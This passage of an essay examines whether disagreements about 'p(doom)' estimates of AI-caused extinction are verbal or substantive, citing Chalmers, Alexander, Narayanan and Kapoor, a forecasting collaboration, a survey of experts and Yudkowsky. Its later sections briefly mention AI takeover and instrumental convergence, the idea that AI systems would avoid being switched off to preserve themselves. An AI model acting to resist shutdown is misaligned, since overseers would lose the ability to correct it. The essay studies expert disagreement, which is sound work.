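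On Moss's view, Emil contradicts Dora, and he may be right to hear her statement as a claim to knowledge. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. If this rule covers probabilities, Dora presents her 20% as knowledge by stating it flatly, and Emil can reply "You don't know that" without being confused about Bayesian probability. Hubinger avoids the problem by saying "I personally think". Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk would be a reason not to state any figure flatly.

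Moss also discusses cases in which good statistics don't give a person knowledge. Someone may know that a bird is yellow because 90% of birds with its call are yellow, but she doesn't know that a particular man got into a rodeo without paying just because 90% of the people there did. Easwaran explains that, for Moss, a legal or moral rule requires the person judging this man to consider that he may differ from the rest. Ethics scholars who study software that judges people by group statistics will recognise this concern. A similar rule for p(doom) would require people who claim to know it to consider that AI may differ from every technology or species they have compared it with.

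Emil's answer is therefore a real objection unless Dora is only reporting her own state of mind, and a safety researcher can't dismiss it by explaining what a credence is. But none of these accounts implies that Dora has counted anything, so a listener who thinks she is stating a frequency has misunderstood her, whichever account is right.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what some word in it means. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from its front to its side and then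 its back. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then try to state at least part of their disagreement. If they can, and the disagreement they state isn't about the meaning of another word, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find anything to dispute without the word "planet", but people who argue about free will may find that they still disagree about whether anyone deserves punishment.

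Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another. People can also agree merely verbally, when they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Two researchers who both say "My p(doom) is 10%" may be doing this if one means extinction by 2036 and the other means a permanent loss of human control at any time.

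Scott Alexander tries something like Chalmers's test in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He imagines a critic who accepts that a good forecaster's number behaves in every way like the chance of an event, but insists that it is something else. Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability". His shmrobability that people will land on Mars before 2050 is 66%, and his shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%. He tells readers to treat these numbers exactly like probabilities.

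This fully answers someone who objects only to the word, but the final instruction brings back the main point that his better critics dispute. Chalmers's subscript gambit, a version of his test, shows how. It replaces a disputed word with a new term for each of its meanings. Let probability₁ be a person's degree of belief. Let probability₂ be a degree of belief that has also earned trust, because the forecasters behind it have a good record on similar questions and other good forecasters arrive at much the same figure. The Samotsvety team's 17% for a presidential impeachment was both. Alexander's 20% for extinction is a probability₁, and he would have to argue that it is a probability₂. People who accept both definitions can still disagree about whether to rely on the 20% as they would on the 17%.

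The table applies the ban to Alexander and to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their essays don't discuss these exact sentences, so the answers are inferences from what they wrote.

| Sentence without "probability", "chance" or "likely" | Alexander | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 would surprise Alexander about as much as drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls in 100 | Yes | No reason to deny it |
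| Alexander got the 20 by counting past cases or from a tested model | No | No |
| The evidence gives other people good reason to be closer to 20 than to 1 | Apparently yes | No |
| It is useful for well-informed people to publish such numbers | Yes | Doubtful for extinction |
| A government may restrict AI development because of such a number | Not discussed | No, unless it can justify the number to the public |

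They agree about the first two sentences, which cover much of what people argue about online. A critic who complains that Alexander made up his number and a defender who replies that it was only a credence are describing the same thing. They still disagree about the next two sentences after the ban, and would disagree about the last if a safety researcher defended it, so the dispute is what Chalmers calls partly verbal.

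His test can also fail. If English had only one moral word, "good", then banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, although these would still be real. "Probability" and its synonyms might be almost as basic. Dora and Emil would find it hard to say how they disagree without "chance", "likely", "credence" or "expect". Comparing with an urn avoids this problem, because Dora can say that her urn has 20 red balls and Emil that his has one, and they still disagree.

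### What should count as a probability

Some disputes about words are worth having. Chalmers acknowledges that it matters a great deal whether a court counts an act as murder or a community counts it as torture, even when everyone agrees about what happened.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell think that many arguments that look merely verbal are metalinguistic negotiations, in which people argue about how a word should be used. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chilli and agree about how it tastes, but one calls it spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They are settling how to use "spicy" in their kitchen, and they care because cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish once everyone calls it spicy. Plunkett and Sundell also distinguish what an argument is about from the reason people have it. The cooks' argument is about the word "spicy", and they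 have it because they want different amounts of spice in the dish.

Calling a number a "probability" also has consequences in government. Officials who compare the costs and benefits of a policy multiply the loss from a disaster by its probability. A 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the officials value a life at £2 million, that is a loss of £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth £1.6 trillion.

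The sums can get much larger when people also count everyone who might ever be born. Almost any probability above zero then outweighs everything else in the budget. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. They say the idea has a strong hold on the AI safety community. But if the officials file the 1% as one adviser's opinion, they won't use it in this kind of calculation.

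Alexander and a critic could therefore agree about how he arrived at 20% and still have good reason to argue about what to call it. Calling it a "shmrobability" wouldn't end this argument, because a finance ministry would still have to decide whether its rules for probabilities also apply to shmrobabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits this interpretation quite well. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they think such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to using them in public policy. If they thought the forecasts were meaningless, they should object to every use of them.

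Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that these negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. AI policy seems to support her. Two ministers could agree to keep p(doom) out of their cost-benefit analysis and still disagree about whether to license large AI models, and they could have that disagreement without using the word "probability". A decision about the word would change which calculations officials are allowed to do, but they would still have to decide how much danger justifies how much restriction.

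### Agreement in principle, disagreement in numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is the best evidence that part of the disagreement is about words. They largely agree with Alexander in principle and call their objection empirical. They accept that forecasts of extinction from AI could become more reliable, though they don't expect it.

They already understand credences and don't need the idea explained. In the preface they added in 2026, they say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that they aren't trying to persuade safety researchers to stop talking in probabilities.

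But Narayanan and Kapoor also make a complaint in the preface that isn't about wording. They think the culture around p(doom) reflects a view of AI safety that centres on extinction and superintelligence, and that this gets in the way of a broader kind of safety. They are also unusually sympathetic critics. Alex Hanna, who dismissed Bayesians' numbers in general, may differ more with Alexander than they do about what a probability is.

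If the disagreement were only about words, people who used "probability" in the same way would give similar answers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they discussed each other's arguments and estimated the probability of the same outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

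The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Confusion about the word "probability" can't plausibly explain a gap this large, because the participants shared a question, were all willing to state a credence, and had plenty of time to clear up misunderstandings. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and expected even the best of these to close only a small part of the gap. The project shows that people can agree on the word and still disagree enormously about the risk. But the institute didn't recruit the participants as ethics scholars and safety researchers, so we can't tell from the project how much of the disagreement between those two communities is about the risk itself.

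Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found disagreements that don't involve probabilities. Field asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
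| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that people could switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, and contrasts it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who saw AI as a tool also tended to want advanced AI sooner.

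Some of this disagreement could also be about words. Two engineers might agree about everything a system will do and still disagree about whether it has a "goal". Whether risks are "overstated" depends on whose statements a respondent has in mind, which may be why 43% of the experts agreed that the risks are overstated although 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. The statement about turning AIs off is a better test of whether the groups disagree about more than words, because it is about what people will be able to do. The groups gave clearly different answers to it, and no definition of "probability" would resolve that difference.

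Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, and 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

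The survey is weak evidence about the two communities. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Field didn't sample ethics scholars as a group, though one respondent made a typical AI ethics point, that the pressing risk is corporations using AI unethically rather than an evil AI.

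### Yudkowsky's case against p(doom)

Some people who are very worried about AI dislike p(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is probably the best-known person warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post that reproduces his argument, he wants people to stop trading the figures, though many assume that he popularised p(doom).

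Several of his reasons could have come from a critic of AI safety. He says p(doom) works socially like an astrological sign, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people use a high figure to show commitment. He thinks most people lack the calibration training they would need to give a meaningful answer. He also wants probabilities that depend on what people do about the danger, and he points out that two people with the same number may have very different ideas about how AI will develop.

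Yudkowsky also calls the numbers "pretty rough log-odds", meaning that they come from a vague sense of scale on which every tenfold change in the odds is an equal step. If a person's credence is 10%, or odds of 1:9, and their sense of the odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the range runs from 1:90 to 10:9, or from about 1% to 53%. Yudkowsky worries that people may distort their own thinking by forcing such an intuition into a number, and he avoids doing it himself.

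He suggests asking people instead for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would show much more about how they think AI works, but one reader of the post asked whose policy he meant, since a rule that the United Nations could enforce differs from one that a single company could adopt. Another compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within 50 years. No policy could guarantee that, so the person answering would have to decide how small a risk of invasion counts as prevention, and would again be estimating probabilities.

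Other readers defended p(doom), or something like it. One thought that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have a rough estimate of its probability, because it helps them choose what to work on. Another asked why numbers would make thinking harder, when they let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. But the post reports that the safety researcher Neel Nanda had declined to give an interviewer his figure. He wasn't very confident in it, and he thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

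An AI ethics scholar could give Nanda's answer word for word. A safety researcher who would consider her evasive for giving it should think the same of Nanda, but it is hard to believe that he is being evasive.

### What would settle the rest

At least three disagreements would remain if everyone used "probability" in the same way.

Raising the probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 10% means moving from odds of 1:99 to odds of 1:9, which takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Nobody has produced evidence that both sides accept as this strong. Forecasters could look for it by finding nearer events about which people at 1% and people at 10% make different predictions.

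Suppose someone at 1% gives a 2% chance to AI causing a trillion dollars of damage within five years, and someone at 10% gives it a 20% chance. If it happens, an observer should multiply by ten the odds that the more worried forecaster has the better picture of AI. If it doesn't, the odds should shift towards the calmer forecaster, but only by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. It would take 12 unrelated questions like this, all ending without a disaster, to favour the calmer forecaster by a factor of ten, so disasters would settle this disagreement much faster than their absence would.

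Experiments on AI systems might settle the disagreement better than waiting for disasters, if both sides trusted the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot check of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. One person did the coding and the sample was tiny, so the true share of papers that cite one could be over a quarter. Still, a sceptic has little reason to be persuaded by a result that only the worried side has checked.

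The same paper doubts that testing can ever produce a precise probability, because no set of tests can cover the unlimited number of ways people can use a general-purpose AI system. It recommends demanding stronger evidence of safety when a failure would be worse, without setting a numerical limit. A regulator who followed this advice might not need to choose between 1% and 10%, since either would be far too high for a licence, but a finance minister would, because the amount worth spending could differ tenfold.

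The two sides disagree about whether a government may coerce people on the basis of a probability estimate that nobody can fully explain. No experiment can settle what a government owes the people it restricts, but the two sides could narrow their disagreement by considering cases that don't involve AI. Suppose a volcanologist with an excellent record tells a mayor that she thinks there is a 10% chance of an eruption this week, but can't fully explain why. Most people would probably let the mayor evacuate the town for a few days, but far fewer would let him close it for ten years on the same grounds. If both sides agree about these cases, they agree that an unexplained judgement can sometimes justify coercion, and they can argue about how long a restriction lasts, who pays for it and how good the expert's record has to be.

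Narayanan and Kapoor already accept some of this. They write that a forecast doesn't need to satisfy every reasonable person when the stakes of a policy are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption. They also think a forecaster with a good record of predicting AI milestones deserves some trust about future ones. A safety researcher could reply that a temporary limit on the largest AI systems is more like the evacuation than the ten-year closure. Her opponents would ask who decides when the limit ends and point out that she has no forecasting record like the volcanologist's.

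**Whether stating numbers does harm.** Critics fear that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement, and Yudkowsky fears that people will treat their answer to a question about AI as a badge. Alexander thinks that without numbers, people are left with vague words, which also mislead. These are all predictions about how readers and listeners respond, so researchers could test them. Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines can't settle the matter, because they didn't vary whether a warning included a percentage.

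In a better experiment, researchers would give officials one of three briefings on the same danger: one that AI "could" cause human extinction, one that adds "I think there's about a 10% chance", and one that gives the 10% with its range and basis. They would then ask the officials how strong they thought the evidence was, and have them divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction and dealing with harms such as faulty benefits software. If the officials who saw only the bare 10% rated the evidence as stronger than the others did, the critics would be right about how the number misleads. If those who saw "could" gave widely different answers when asked how likely extinction was, Alexander would be right about the problem with leaving the number out. The same experiment could easily produce both results.
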